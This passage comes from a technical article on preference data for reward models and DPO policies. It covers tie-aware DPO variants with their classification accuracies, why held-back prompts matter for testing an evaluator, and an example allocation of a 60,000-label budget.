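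They tested both tie-aware versions of DPO on translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made translations worse. The tie-aware versions performed as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference policy.

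Chen and colleagues also used the trained policies' implicit margins to classify new pairs as a win for one side or a tie. The test had 3,980 pairs of each kind:

| Classification rule | Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, both kinds | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper | Rao-Kupper DPO, both kinds | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
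| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs only | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| Davidson | DPO, both kinds | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| Davidson | Davidson DPO, both kinds | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Training on ties lowered accuracy somewhat on clear pairs but raised it more on tied ones. The policy trained without ties often gave one response a near-certain chance of winning when the pair had no real winner. Its margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. An evaluator with that fault would reward a policy for differences that don't matter.

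A tie option also makes labels more informative for evaluators. Suppose the Rao-Kupper model holds with ν = 3, and annotators who see no difference toss a coin if forced to choose. For two equally good responses, the Fisher information about d is then 0.14 per forced choice and 0.28 per label with ties allowed. The information doubles because half the forced choices would have been coin tosses.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on forced choices also underestimates the size of every reward gap. With the same ν, a true gap of 2.0 shrinks to 1.61 and a gap of 0.2 to 0.15. The order of the responses stays correct, so this affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-N sampling. The paper offers a correction for datasets without tie labels.

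Ties can also come from known answers. In conference slides also titled *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen reports better results on school maths problems when two correct solutions count as a tie. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose another extension of the Bradley-Terry model, intended to handle inconsistent labels as well as ties.

Evidence from human annotators is missing because Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both lacked suitable human data and used ties assigned by machines. People may call a tie when they can't tell which answer is better. An annotator who knows no physics might call the "superposition" and "entanglement" explanations of Schrödinger's cat equally good, and the evaluator would learn that the difference doesn't matter. Annotators therefore need separate options for "equally good" and "can't tell".

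### Holding prompts back

Researchers often train the reward model and the policy on different prompts. Razin and colleagues split 41,419 UltraFeedback pairs, training reward models on 33,135 and using the prompts from the other 8,284 to train policies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) collects comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round and runs PPO on a separate, unlabelled set.

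Neither compares this with reusing the reward model's prompts, which may help. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which derives its reward from a model trained on demonstrations, found that the reward generalised better to the PPO prompts when they overlapped with the demonstration prompts, although training still helped with less overlap. A reward model trained on comparisons may behave differently. The debate experiments also showed that separate prompts offer little protection against tricks that fool an evaluator on any prompt.

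The stronger reason to split prompts is to test the evaluator. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a *reward-model generalization gap*, which compares how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of responses it learned from with how well it does on the optimised policy's responses. To measure it, a developer keeps some prompts out of training for both the reward model and the policy, has the trained policy answer them, and asks people to compare the answers. Setting aside part of the original dataset isn't enough, because it contains none of the trained policy's responses. The developer also has to reserve part of the labelling budget for these new comparisons.

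The held-back prompts should come from the same source as the prompts the policy trains on. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of PPO policies less well the more test prompts the researchers paraphrased. More responses per prompt improved the prediction, though the improvement was smaller in larger test sets.

A held-out test loses its value if developers use it too often. If they choose the best of 50 training runs by their scores on the same prompts, they favour whichever run happens to suit those prompts. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that nobody has used to make decisions.

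### A budget of 60,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 60,000 labels for a reward model and a DPO policy. Splitting them evenly would give the policy several times the 5,000 to 10,000 pairs that were enough for Melikidze and colleagues, and the reward model fewer than the 40,000 that theirs needed. One reasonable allocation shares the labels instead:

| What to buy | Labels | Evaluator | Policy |
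|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs with a large expected gap | 40,000 | Train on all | Train on about 10,000 |
| 6,000 trade-offs, with ties allowed | 6,000 | Train with a tie-aware loss | Leave out |
| 8,000 pairs of the trained policy's responses | 8,000 | Retrain | Leave out |
| 2,000 test pairs, three labels each | 6,000 | Test | Test |

The 40,000 pairs should come from a varied pool of models, and the source of a response shouldn't predict whether it wins. The starting policy should write both responses in 10,000 of these pairs, including those for safety prompts. With the 8,000 later pairs, this makes a third of the evaluator's training data on-policy. The policy should train on the pairs whose chosen responses are best, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected ones.

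To find trade-offs, the developer needs separate ratings for accuracy, brevity and other qualities. Such ratings may help the policy too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared 14 preference datasets and found that machine-made data with a rating for each quality produced the best DPO policies. If annotators had to choose a winner in the 6,000 trade-offs and were right 55% of the time, about 2,700 labels would be wrong. Under the Rao-Kupper model, allowing ties would reduce that to about 1,300.

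The two models can share data without sharing a network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) tried to use a single network for both roles but failed, because the reward model had at most 60,000 samples while the policy went through 2 million episodes.

A developer with less money could use human labels only for the evaluator. In *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA trained the reward model on 10,000 human-labelled examples and used known answers and automated judges to label the policy's pairs. On pairs that were hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and a language-model judge 54%. A policy trained on the reward model's labels inherits its mistakes, which makes the human-labelled test more important.

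Half of the test pairs should come from the original pool and half from the trained policy. If the evaluator agrees with the majority label on about 80% of pairs, 1,000 pairs of each kind are enough to detect a drop of roughly five points. A drop may mean that the evaluator is less accurate on the trained policy's responses, or only that those responses are closer in quality. The three labels per pair help distinguish these explanations. If annotators agree with one another equally often on both kinds of pairs, but the evaluator agrees with them less on the trained policy's pairs, the evaluator is less accurate there.

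The developer should report the evaluator's accuracy separately for clear contrasts, trade-offs and the policy's own responses, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. The variance of the evaluator's rewards across the policy's responses shows whether the policy can still learn from those rewards.

The main test of the policy is how often people prefer its answers on the held-back prompts to its answers from before training. During training, a drop in the log-probability of the chosen responses will reveal likelihood displacement, and refusal rates on unsafe prompts will show whether it is making the policy less safe. If the developer uses the evaluator for reinforcement learning, a second reward model that plays no part in training can give early warning of over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between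 the two models' scores as a measure of this problem.

To check whether the 6,000 near-tie trade-offs were worth buying, the developer can train one version of the evaluator with them and another with 6,000 extra clear contrasts, held out of the main set for this purpose, then compare the two on the policy's responses. This takes more computing but no new labels. If the trade-offs don't help, the developer can spend the next budget on clear contrasts, which both models can use.
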